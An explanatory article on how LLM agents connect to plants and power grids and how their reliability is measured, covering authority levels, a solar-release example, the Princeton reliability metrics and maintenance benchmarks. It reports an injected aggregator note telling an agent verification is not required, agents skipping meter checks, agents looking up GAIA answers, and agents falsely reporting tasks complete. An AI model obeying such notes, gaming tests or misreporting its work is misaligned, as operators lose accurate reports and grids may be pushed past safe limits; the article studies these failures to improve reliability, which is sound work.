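# Reliability of LLM agents in industrial and energy operations

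## How agents connect to plants and power grids

An LLM agent is a large language model that works toward a goal by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Engineers have begun to connect such agents to factories, buildings and power grids, where the tools can read the temperature of a bearing, run a simulator that predicts the load on a power line or, in some designs, send the command that opens a valve. The agent's reliability depends on the model, but also on which equipment the agent can reach, who keeps its data correct, and what it may do before a person checks its work.

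### From the sensor to the accounts department

Industrial sites and grids run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, while information technology (IT) handles business data. In its 2023 security guide, NIST, the US standards institute, describes the control loop as the basic unit of OT. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target called the set point, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or switch changes the process. If a tank should be at 80 °C and the thermometer reads 78, the controller opens the steam valve a little and then checks the temperature again. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer running a program that an engineer wrote for that machine.

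SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the next layer up. It collects telemetry, the measurements that equipment sends automatically, from across a site or grid, displays it on control-room screens and sends operators' commands back to the equipment. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, so the readings on screen are always slightly old. A data archive called a historian keeps the readings for later analysis. The layers above these are manufacturing execution systems, which track orders through the shop floor, then maintenance software, which holds work orders and repair histories, and enterprise software for stock, purchasing and accounts.

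Hazardous plants often also have a safety instrumented system, which uses its own sensors and logic to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers often keep this system independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls, such as a bad command from an agent, does not disable the shutdown.

Engineers commonly number the layers by the Purdue model. The cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, CISA and ASD's ACSC, in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), use it to sort established and potential uses of AI:

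| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | SCADA, operator screens | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
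| 4–5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

According to the agencies, language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Researchers have tested them at much lower levels.

Operators kept OT separate from IT for practical reasons. Early OT had little in common with office computing. It ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware and had no link to the outside. Ordinary IT practices also do harm in a plant. An IT department can reboot a server that hangs and install a security patch promptly, but the owner of a continuous process may have to test a change, have the vendor test it too, and then plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Many older controllers have no encryption or password protection, so they depended largely on isolation for security.

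Cheap standard networking has gradually removed the isolation. With the two sides connected, a company can see production as it happens, a technician can diagnose a remote pumping station from a desk, and maintenance staff can order a bearing before the old one fails. Agents can benefit from these links because one database seldom holds enough information to explain why a compressor keeps tripping. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes maintenance agents that combine alarms, operating data, repair records, manuals and past fault cases. The links also let attackers and faulty software reach equipment whose designers never planned for either.

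As a compromise, NIST recommends letting only neighbouring levels communicate. Firewalls should stop a level 4 device from reaching levels 2, 1 or 0 directly, and a one-way gateway can let data out of the plant but not in. An agent that receives plant data through such a gateway can still misread the data and mislead the people who rely on it, but it cannot send commands to a valve.

### The agent loop

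A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text before it. An ordinary program turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. When the model writes a tool request in the agreed format, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle of action and observation repeats until the model writes a final answer or the cycle reaches a step limit. The accumulated text is the agent's short-term memory. Some agents can also search a long-term store, such as a record of earlier faults and repairs.

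Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built a strictly controlled agent for control rooms in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. It works on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. A digital twin is a computer model of a plant or grid that is updated with its data and used to predict what an action would do. The language model can output only a tool request or a final answer. A layer outside the model rejects requests for tools that are not on an approved list, checks the arguments and counts the steps.

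Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, give two reasons to have tools do the calculating. Predicting the next token does not enforce the physical laws that govern a circuit, and the model has no built-in way to tell a number that a solver computed from one that it generated itself. Both kinds of number appear in the same fluent prose. They therefore assign the request, the plan and the explanation to the model, the arithmetic to trusted solvers, and the release of results to a separate verification step. Mylonas and his co-authors have the outer layer insert every number the operator sees directly from the solver's results. This removes invented numbers, but the solver can still compute correctly from a wrong measurement, and Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that repeatable computation does not make the inputs certain.

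Agents often connect to equipment through a digital twin. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Yuchen Xia, 2026) presents a design, developed at Stuttgart, in which the twin gives the agent a description of the current state and a set of functions it may call, then translates those calls into machine operations. Other agents connect only to maintenance or enterprise software. In principle, an agent could write directly to a PLC, but a call to a large model commonly takes seconds, far too long for a control loop that repeats in milliseconds. An agent working at this level would more sensibly change a set point or limit and let the PLC hold it.

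That division also separates LLM agents from two other kinds of automatic control. A conventional controller applies a fixed rule. The most common type, the PID controller, adds three terms based on the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. The same inputs and internal state always give the same output, and an engineer can analyse the rule on paper. Yuchen Xia calls this type of system an automaton, meaning that it is dependable under the conditions its designers foresaw but cannot adapt to others. A reinforcement-learning controller learns its rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, based on a numerical reward for good results such as low energy use at a comfortable temperature. After training, it is typically still a function from measurements to commands, specialised for one plant or a family of similar ones.

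An LLM agent takes its task in words, may get requests nobody planned for, and can choose a different sequence of tools each time. Developers also usually build randomness into a model's output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. An agent can also choose a target and have a conventional or learned controller keep the process there.

### Four levels of authority

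An agent's authority, meaning what it is permitted to do, is separate from its capability. Ren and colleagues rank industrial agents on five levels of capability, from tool assistant to self-evolving system, but even a very capable model can have read-only access. Four levels of authority matter to operators.

An agent with read-only authority retrieves and summarises data. This is the safest arrangement, but it still carries some risk to the equipment. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* warns that active scanning of OT networks can cause downtime, so it is better to read from the historian than from the controllers. An advisory agent also proposes actions, which a person then carries out. This safeguard depends on how well that person can judge the proposal, and Rojas and colleagues argue that an operator cannot judge a number's credibility without running the trusted tool again.

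An agent that acts after approval prepares a command and waits for a person to approve it. In the Greek control-room design, each approval releases a single-use token tied to the user, the session, the tool and the exact arguments, so approval of one command cannot authorise another. Both this arrangement and plain advice count as advisory use. In closed-loop use, the agent's command reaches the equipment with no person in between. An action check, which is a program outside the agent, may still approve or reject each proposed action. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), for example, runs every proposed grid command through a simulated network before releasing it. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

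### A request to release solar power

Solar plants raise the voltage on the local distribution line they feed, especially around midday, when the sun is strong and demand is low. The grid operator therefore caps how much power each plant may export. When conditions allow, the plants request higher caps, and an agent has to decide whether to grant them. This task recurs throughout what follows.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Qianxue Xia, 2026) simulates a distribution line with 26 solar installations totalling 8.13 megawatts. In each case, two to five installations that are exporting at most a fifth of what they could request a release. Afterwards, the voltage at every point must be between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, or 114 to 126 volts for a 120-volt supply. The agent has seven tools, which fetch the request, estimate the state of the grid, predict the effect of an action, list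 the available smart meters, read them, try out part of the release, and submit a decision.

The request arrives as text, and in some of Xia's cases that text includes a note from the aggregator (the company that manages the plants as a group) that verification is not required. Because a model receives instructions and data in the same stream, it may treat the note as an order.

The operator gets measurements from its own SCADA sensors at the substation and a few other points, and from the solar plants, which report their output and voltage through the cloud services of vendors and aggregators. The plants' reports can be false, either by accident or because someone has broken into the service. Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three large vendors.

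The line has far too few sensors to measure every point. A program called a state estimator fills the gaps by combining the measurements with forecasts of customer demand and computing the voltages that fit best. In the simulation, the true loads differ from the forecasts with a standard deviation of 30%. Because the estimator has almost no redundant data for checking a solar plant's report, a false report can shift the estimate while barely changing the result of the statistical test for bad data.

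The digital twin then predicts how much the release will raise the voltage, and this rise is added to the estimate of the present voltage. If the highest estimate is 1.036 and the predicted rise is 0.010, the result is 1.046, which is under the limit. But the twin depends on stored records of wiring, ratings and device settings. If these records place a plant on the wrong phase (most grids carry power on three), the twin computes the rise on the wrong wire.

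The agent can now approve the release in full or in part, reject it, or escalate the decision to a human operator. It could first read smart meters near the plants, which are a separate source of evidence. But unless something outside the agent enforces that step, the agent can skip it and approve on the estimate alone. If the true starting voltage was 1.042, the release will end at 1.052, over the limit. An action check that uses the same estimate and the same twin will also predict 1.046 and pass the release. This is the problem of shared evidence, where the agent and its check rely on the same data.

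A careful agent sends a command in stages. It can first apply up to half of the release as a test and compare the change at the meters with the prediction. A command can still go wrong between the control centre and the plant. If the instruction is "raise the cap by 200 kilowatts" and the acknowledgement is lost, a second attempt may raise the cap by 400 kilowatts in total. An instruction that states the new cap avoids this error.

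The last step is to check the result, and meter error can make this check wrong. Xia gives the smart meters a fixed error with a standard deviation of 0.3%. A true voltage of 1.052 can then read as 1.049, so the agent records a success even though the voltage is still too high. The agent can also make the opposite error at every step. If it distrusts everything, it will refuse safe requests and waste solar power that the line could have carried.

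### Why mistakes cost more here

A voltage a fraction of a percent over the limit is one of the milder things that can go wrong. It breaches a standard and may wear equipment if it lasts, but it rarely endangers anyone. Other commands can cause permanent damage, such as a burnt-out transformer or a spoiled batch of chemicals, whereas an employee can correct a wrong spreadsheet or restore a deleted file. Faults on a grid also spread. In an example from NIST, a failed communications link leaves a utility unable to monitor or control part of its system. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes a wide-area blackout that can reach refineries and water treatment.

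The agencies warn that where AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Restarting is the usual fix for malfunctioning software, but it may itself interrupt the process. So an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave the equipment in a state that somebody has to deal with immediately.

Records can become inaccurate over the long life of operational technology (OT). OT components typically last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT components, and whole OT systems can last more than 20. During that time, crews move connections, replace inverters and change settings, but the records are not always updated. Qianxue Xia notes that distribution records are wrong often enough that working out which customer is on which phase from meter data is an active research topic. An agent that passed its acceptance test with accurate records can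 therefore start making bad decisions years later, even if nobody has changed the model.

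## How an agent's reliability is measured

Developers usually test an agent by running it once on each of a fixed set of tasks and reporting the share it completed. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, notes that many such tests leave out repeated runs, reworded requests and changes over time. An average success rate also counts every failure equally, even when the consequences differ. In the solar release task, refusing a safe request wastes some power, while approving an unsafe one pushes the voltage over its limit.

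### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of succeeding on each release request, with random failures. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the requests and always fails on the other 10%, perhaps because those involve plants that the records place on the wrong phase. Both score 90% in an ordinary test.

If each agent is given the same randomly chosen request five times, agent A has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting all five right. Agent B has a 90% chance, because it either always succeeds or always fails on a given request. Researchers call this measure pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed. Agent A scores higher on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with 99.999% against 90% for B. Pass@k suits work like programming, where a developer can run several attempts through a test suite and keep one that passes. Pass^k is more relevant for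 a command that changes the voltage on a live line.

Most operators would prefer agent B, because one run on each kind of request exposes its failures. The operator can then correct the records or send those requests to a person. Agent A's failures follow no pattern, so somebody has to check all of its decisions. Five successful runs on a request are little evidence of reliability, since A succeeds five times in a row 59% of the time.

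The preference for B depends on the test covering the requests that B gets wrong. If the test misses them, B will make the same mistake each time they come up, on every line where the operator installs it. Agent A can also be the better choice if a trustworthy check catches its errors before any command is sent, because a second attempt will usually succeed.

### The Princeton framework

In Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University team sets out measures that can tell such agents apart. The team looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control define reliability, and found four recurring concerns:

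- **Consistency:** does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task?
- **Robustness:** does it keep working when conditions change?
- **Predictability:** does its stated confidence indicate whether it has succeeded?
- **Safety:** how often does it break rules, and how serious are the consequences?

Twelve metrics cover these dimensions. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

**Outcome consistency** compares the results of repeated runs:

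C = (1/T) × Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeeded, and Σₜ is the sum over all tasks. The squared term is 1 if every run of a task had the same result and 0 if half succeeded and half failed. It equals 1 − pₜ(1 − pₜ)/0.25, where pₜ(1 − pₜ) is the variance of the results and 0.25 is the largest variance a pass/fail result can have. Agent A has a success rate of 0.9 on each task, so its score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Agent B has a success rate of either 1 or 0 on each task, so its score is 1.

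Those are the scores after very many runs. With only a few runs, an erratic agent looks steadier than it is, because its results sometimes agree by chance. Over five runs per task, agent A would score 0.71 on average, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 instead of 0.

The other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it spent. Order can matter a great deal on a grid. An agent can see the effect of a trial release if it reads the smart meters once before the release and once after, but not if it takes both readings afterwards.

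**Fault robustness** compares success with and without fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose during a test:

F = min(A₁ / A₀, 1)

A₀ is the success rate under normal conditions, and A₁ is the rate with injected faults. The score is A₁/A₀, capped at 1 because A₁ can exceed A₀ by chance. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Because the score is relative to A₀, an agent that fails most tasks can still score 1 if the faults don't lower its success rate. Rabanser and colleagues use the same ratio for reworded instructions and for changes in data format, such as a different way of writing dates.

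**Calibration** compares the agent's confidence with its results. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, on a scale of 0 to 100, and sorted the answers into bins:

P = 1 − Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) × |yⱼ − cⱼ|

N is the total number of answers and nⱼ the number in bin j. In that bin, yⱼ is the share of tasks that succeeded and cⱼ is the average confidence, as a fraction. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so overconfidence and underconfidence count equally. Princeton University's *Methodology* page specifies ten bins of equal width. If an agent reports 95% confidence on 80 tasks and gets 60 (75%) right, then reports 65% confidence on 20 more and gets 13 (65%) right, the first group has a gap of 0.20 and the second has none. The first group makes up 80% of the answers, so the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.84.

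An agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still not show which decisions to escalate. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the bad decisions. The framework therefore also measures discrimination, which compares the agent's confidence on each task it completed with its confidence on each task it failed. The score is the share of these pairs in which the agent was more confident about the completed task, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The framework's Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure). It rewards both calibration and discrimination, and the framework uses it as the overall predictability score.

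**Safety** combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the breach is:

S = 1 − V × W

V is the share of tasks with at least one violation. W is the average severity over those tasks, where each task's worst violation counts as 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The published tables give compliance, which is 1 − V, and harm, which is 1 − W. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of its tasks scores 0.99 overall, as does an agent with low-severity violations on 4%. That weighting may be tolerable for airline refunds, but few grid operators would treat one burnt-out transformer as equivalent to four brief voltage excursions.

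The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare and averaging would hide them. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead, so that a good score elsewhere cannot make up for a loss of safety. If safety were included in the average, an agent that scored 0.85 on each of the other dimensions and caused a catastrophe on 1% of tasks would have a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its overall score from 0.85 to 0.885.

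### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two general benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and in its airline tasks the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under the airline's rules. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

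The design included five runs of each task under identical conditions, plus runs with five rewordings of the instructions, with altered data formats, and with faults injected into tool calls at a probability of 0.2. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Results still varied because rounding in the calculations can depend on how busy the server is. Agents running at a higher temperature may well be less consistent than these figures suggest.

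Over the 24 months of releases, success rates rose but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, reports success rates between 16.7% and 80.0% and overall reliability between 0.69 and 0.87.

Part of this contrast comes from how the scores work. The least accurate model gets 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency, largely because it fails so consistently. These high starting scores leave it less room to improve. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a model that answers only 12.9% of the questions correctly ties for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. Operators should therefore always read a consistency score together with the success rate.

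Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the models. *New Paper*, a post in the study authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives a lower range of 30% to 75%, based on an earlier version of the study. The formula in that version mistakenly gave a task zero whenever its runs disagreed at all, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. The current version corrects this error.

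The airline-task scores below, for three of the models, show how unevenly the dimensions have changed. They come from Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
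| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The success rate nearly quadrupled from the oldest model to the newest, while outcome consistency barely changed. But the differences in consistency come from very few tasks. The published scores for these three models fit three runs per task, not five (79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts). If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. These counts are enough to show that inconsistency persists, but a one-task difference is far too small to rank the two OpenAI models.

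Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. One proposed explanation is that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so they vary more from run to run. Agents tended to pick similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Calibration improved clearly, and on the tracker it now ranges from 0.36 to 0.93. Discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75, and on GAIA some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even at 0.75, if one failed task is paired with one successful task, the agent is more confident about the failed one in about a quarter of pairs. A rule that escalates every low-confidence decision would therefore still miss many bad decisions. Agents in the study reported their confidence after finishing, when they could review the whole transcript, whereas an agent controlling a power line would need to judge its command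 before sending it.

The most common safety violation was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5 broke a rule on 6.4% of the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.6. This gives the safety score of 0.96 in the table, which looks more reassuring than the violation rate.

### Why the fault scores are so high

Twelve of the 15 models on the tracker score at least 0.95 for fault robustness, so the metric is near its ceiling. The models are less robust to reworded instructions, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. This matters in a control room because two shift engineers rarely phrase a request the same way.

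The high fault scores are weaker evidence of industrial agents' reliability than they seem, because the test was mild. According to the published procedure, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Each call has a 0.2 probability of an injected fault, so the chance that a fault reaches the agent is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2% per call. An agent that makes 20 calls would have roughly a one in three chance of encountering any such fault.

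Most of the faults were also easy to notice, since 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections. These loud faults return an explicit error. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty responses. None of the faults was designed to be fully quiet, meaning a complete and plausible result that is wrong, such as a voltage reading that is slightly too low. Agents do much worse in studies that use lasting or quiet faults. Even in this mild test, one model kept only 62% of its normal success rate on GAIA.

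### Applying the measures to plants and grids

Neither benchmark involves physical equipment. Only the agent changes the airline database during a run, and researchers can restore it exactly before the next one, but the load on a power line changes while the agent is working, and operators cannot recreate the same conditions for each run. Repeated runs therefore need a simulator or a digital twin, and the consistency score applies to the real line only to the extent that the simulation resembles it. Success is also harder to establish, because τ-bench compares the final database with a known correct version, whereas plant operators often have only meter readings, which contain errors.

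An agent may also be able to look up the answers to a test. While revising the study, the Princeton team found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file stored alongside the task and from public websites, and it blocked access to both. A maintenance test built from past faults has the same weakness if the agent can search the repair records.

Another limitation is that the study relied on a language model, GPT-4o, to score safety. It read the transcripts, decided whether the agent had broken a rule and rated the severity. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge has reliability problems. Industrial users can avoid many of these by checking for broken rules directly. A simulator can calculate whether a release took any point on the line over the voltage limit, and the log of tool calls shows whether the agent read the meters first. Severity still needs human judgement,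 and engineers who know what a failed transformer costs are better placed than a language model to set its weights.

The framework also does not measure what happens after a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the framework's four dimensions and adds two for systems that act on their surroundings or keep a memory. These are, roughly, whether the system can return to a correct state (recoverability) and whether people can keep it under control (governability). Both matter for an agent that stops halfway through a switching operation.

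Classical engineering defines reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed range of operating conditions, all of which general-purpose agents lack. They offer their metrics as a working substitute. A narrow industrial task fits the classical definition much better. The release agent gets one type of request, the voltage limits define failure, and the operator knows roughly how load and sunshine vary over a year. The operator can therefore estimate a failure rate per demand and compare it with what safety standards require. This rate is the share of cases requiring action in which the system acts wrongly or fails to act.

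### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Unless agents are perfect, their reliability has to be measured separately from their success rate, because two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. One objection is that better models will solve the problem anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by reporting full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks keep appearing as models improve.

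The formula for outcome consistency partly supports the objection. At an average success rate of a, the score cannot fall below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.64 (agent A's score) at 90% success and 0.96 at 99%. So as success rates approach 100%, agents must become consistent on the tasks in the test.

The same reasoning does not apply to conditions outside the test, such as outdated records. Robustness has to be measured by changing the conditions, no matter how capable the model is.

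## Performance on maintenance and building tasks

A maintenance agent might be asked why a chiller, a machine that cools water for air conditioning, is using more power than last month. Most of the work is looking things up in the right order. The agent identifies the machine among several with similar names, lists its sensors and fetches the readings for the right period. It then compares the symptoms with the machine's failure modes, the known ways that type of machine breaks down. Worn bearings, for instance, cause vibration and low oil pressure. The agent may also run a forecasting model to estimate when a reading will cross a limit, then draft a work order, the instruction that sends a technician to the machine. A building agent does similar work but also plans changes, such as a new temperature set point or battery schedule, and usually tries them in a simulator first.

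Each step depends on the one before. If the agent fetches data for Chiller 6 when the fault is in Chiller 9, the technician will go to the wrong machine even if the agent does every later step correctly.

### AssetOpsBench

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on this whole chain of work. The team, mostly from IBM, used data from four chillers and two air-handling units (which condition and circulate a building's air) in a real data centre. The data comprise 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of failure modes and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. The team deliberately left in the gaps and flat stretches that real sensors produce. Over 18 months, it worked with reliability engineers to write 141 scenarios, each pairing a question with a description of a good answer.

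Four specialist agents do the work, one each for sensor data, failure modes, time-series forecasting and work orders. The scenarios include 99 that need one specialist and 42 that need several. Patel and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating the specialists. In Agent-As-Tool, a supervising model calls one specialist, then uses its answer to choose the next step. In Plan-Execute, a planner writes out all the steps first, a reviewer checks the plan, and the specialists carry it out.

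The seven models in the main comparison date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, came first under Agent-As-Tool, completing 65% of the tasks, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick completed 59%. Under Plan-Execute, GPT-4.1 fell to 38%, and the best model scored 46%. One likely reason is that an agent that plans in advance cannot adjust to what it finds in the data. GPT-4.1's plans were also only slightly longer for tasks that needed several specialists, averaging 2.9 steps, compared with 2.6 for tasks that needed one.

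Results were worse still without the specialists. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 27% of tasks when a single agent had every tool and every example in one prompt. The worked examples in the prompts mattered as much as the choice of model. Without them, GPT-4.1 fell from 80% to 33% on 65 of the simpler tasks, and IBM's small Granite 3.3 8B model fell from 60% to 3%.

A language model graded all of these results, so the scores depend on its judgement. To choose a judge, the team had four experts grade a sample of 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on only 69% of judgements. Llama 4 Maverick did better and became the judge, although it was also one of the models under test. Patel and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.79 for whether the agent fetched the right data, but only 0.62 for whether it completed the task, which is the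 headline score. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures compare the judge with the experts or the experts with each other. The grading is too noisy to rank two models six points apart, but noise is unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's 27-point drop between coordination methods.

The team also ran the benchmark as a three-month public competition, which drew more than 250 participants (44% undergraduates and 28% from industry) and over 500 agents. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform runs each entrant's code on hidden scenarios and returns scores and groups of similar failures, but no raw transcripts. This keeps plant data confidential and makes it much harder for agents to look up the answers, as they could on GAIA.

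### The chiller that was off

In scenario 507, a user wants to know how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. The agent has to find the chiller at the right site, pick out the power sensor and fetch the recent readings. From 20 to 25 April, every reading is 0.0 because the chiller was not running. The correct answer is that the data do not support a forecast.

The agent can miss this because a forecasting tool may well accept a column of zeros and return a forecast without any error message, which the agent can then report confidently. A zero could also mean a dead sensor or a lost connection. The chillers have a separate run-status sensor that can help distinguish these cases, but the agent has to think to read it.

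Answering "zero" would not be safe either. In scenario 511, the user asks about the same chiller in almost the same words, but wants a forecast for the week after, based on data from the week of 27 April. The correct response here is to produce the forecast, so the chiller was probably running again by then and a forecast of zero would have been wrong. An agent can only tell the two requests apart by looking at the readings, but Plan-Execute puts the forecasting step in the plan before any specialist has fetched them.

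Patel and colleagues do not give results for scenario 507 by model, but they found related failures across the benchmark. In 881 transcripts from Agent-As-Tool runs, an automated search for failures outside a standard list of 14 types turned up 160 cases of ineffective error recovery and 122 of overstated completion, in which the agent reported a task as done when it was not. It also found 110 cases of confusing or superfluous output. If each overstatement came from a different run, about one run in seven ended with a false report of success. (Invented results after a tool fails are a related problem, covered under tool failures.)

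One failure on the standard list, not asking for clarification when it was needed, occurred in about 10% of cases. As a simple remedy, the team let specialist agents ask the supervisor questions at any point, and Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, or about ten more tasks.

### Is data access the real problem?

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, argue that many of these failures have little to do with reasoning. The benchmark stores its data in separate documents and files, so an agent that needs the number of alarms on a chiller in 2019 has to read many records and count the alarms. Language models are bad at this kind of counting, which a database can do exactly.

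They therefore moved the data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores items such as chillers, sensors and failure modes together with the links between them. The model only translated the question into a database query and put the result into words. On 139 of the scenarios, GPT-4 passed 82%, compared with a 65% baseline for agents working from documents. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each passed 83%. A version that used hand-written queries and answers instead of a language model passed 99%.

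The last figure shows little about agents, because the authors wrote the rules with access to the benchmark's questions, and 53 of the 139 answers came from stored text without searching the graph. The 17-point gain for GPT-4 is more interesting, but the study's other results make it less convincing in three ways.

First, the 82–83% and the 65% come from different scorers. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru regraded their answers by IBM's criteria, GPT-4.1 scored 71% for task completion, which reduced the gain to six points, and the judge was still a different model from the one behind the 65%. The more lenient scorer behind the 82–83% had passed GPT-4o on 21 of 23 forecasting scenarios, although a database query cannot run a forecast.

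The data retrieval score fell from 77% with the document-based agent to 51% with the graph, although better data access ought to improve this score most. The authors attribute the drop entirely to forecasting scenarios, which score zero for retrieval under their design. By their count, at most 35 of the 139 scenarios need forecasting. If all 35 scored zero, the other 104 would average 68% with the graph. The document-based agent would have averaged at least 69% on those 104, even if it had been perfect on the 35. On these numbers, the graph did not improve retrieval even where a query could have answered the question.

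Prompting also had a large effect. With a basic prompt, the same graph gave a pass rate of only 55%, below the document-based agents. The authors raised this to 83% by adding examples and correcting the database description, while testing on the same scenarios. They acknowledge that they changed the query language and prompts along with the storage, and that an ordinary relational database would be a useful comparison. Their company appears to make the graph database they used.

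The claim is plausible for counting and cross-referencing, but the study does not show that data access is the main cause of failure. A query can also return the wrong count without raising an error, for example if the model selects the wrong date range.

### Choosing the repair after an alarm

Many plants detect faults with rules that engineers wrote years ago. When a rule fires, somebody still has to decide what to inspect or repair. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turns 118 such rules, covering 16 types of equipment, into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. In one question, a chiller has been off for three hours but is still drawing more than 5 kilowatts. The options are excessive cooling, an oil heater, clogged filters and too much equipment switched on. The correct answer is the oil heater, because it can keep running while the chiller is off.

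These are single questions with no tools, so they test only one step of an agent's work. De Silva and colleagues compared 29 models. Averaged over equipment types, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6%, GPT-5.4 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.7%. All three models date from the first half of 2026. The questions come from so few rules that the researchers put the effective sample at about 130, which is too small to separate the leading models statistically.

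For comparison, nine engineering practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of 40 questions, and the best scored 67.5%. None was a certified fault-detection specialist, though, and some official answers are vague. For example, "Larger AHU problem" (AHU means air-handling unit) would not help a technician much.

The researchers then changed the questions in several ways:

| Change to the questions | Result |
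|---|---|
| Ten options instead of four | Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 73.6% to 59.8%; only 5 of 29 models exceed 50% |
| Options reordered and relabelled, prompts reworded | Claude Opus 4.6 is right on both versions of 48% of questions |
| Conditions rewritten as ordinary prose | Accuracy falls by 4.2 points on average over 17 models |
| Comparisons reversed, "None of the above" added | Claude Opus 4.6 keeps the old answer 63% of the time and picks the new option 21% |

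On the ten-option questions, a simple program that picks the option whose wording is most similar to the question scored 38.9%, higher than 14 of the 29 models.

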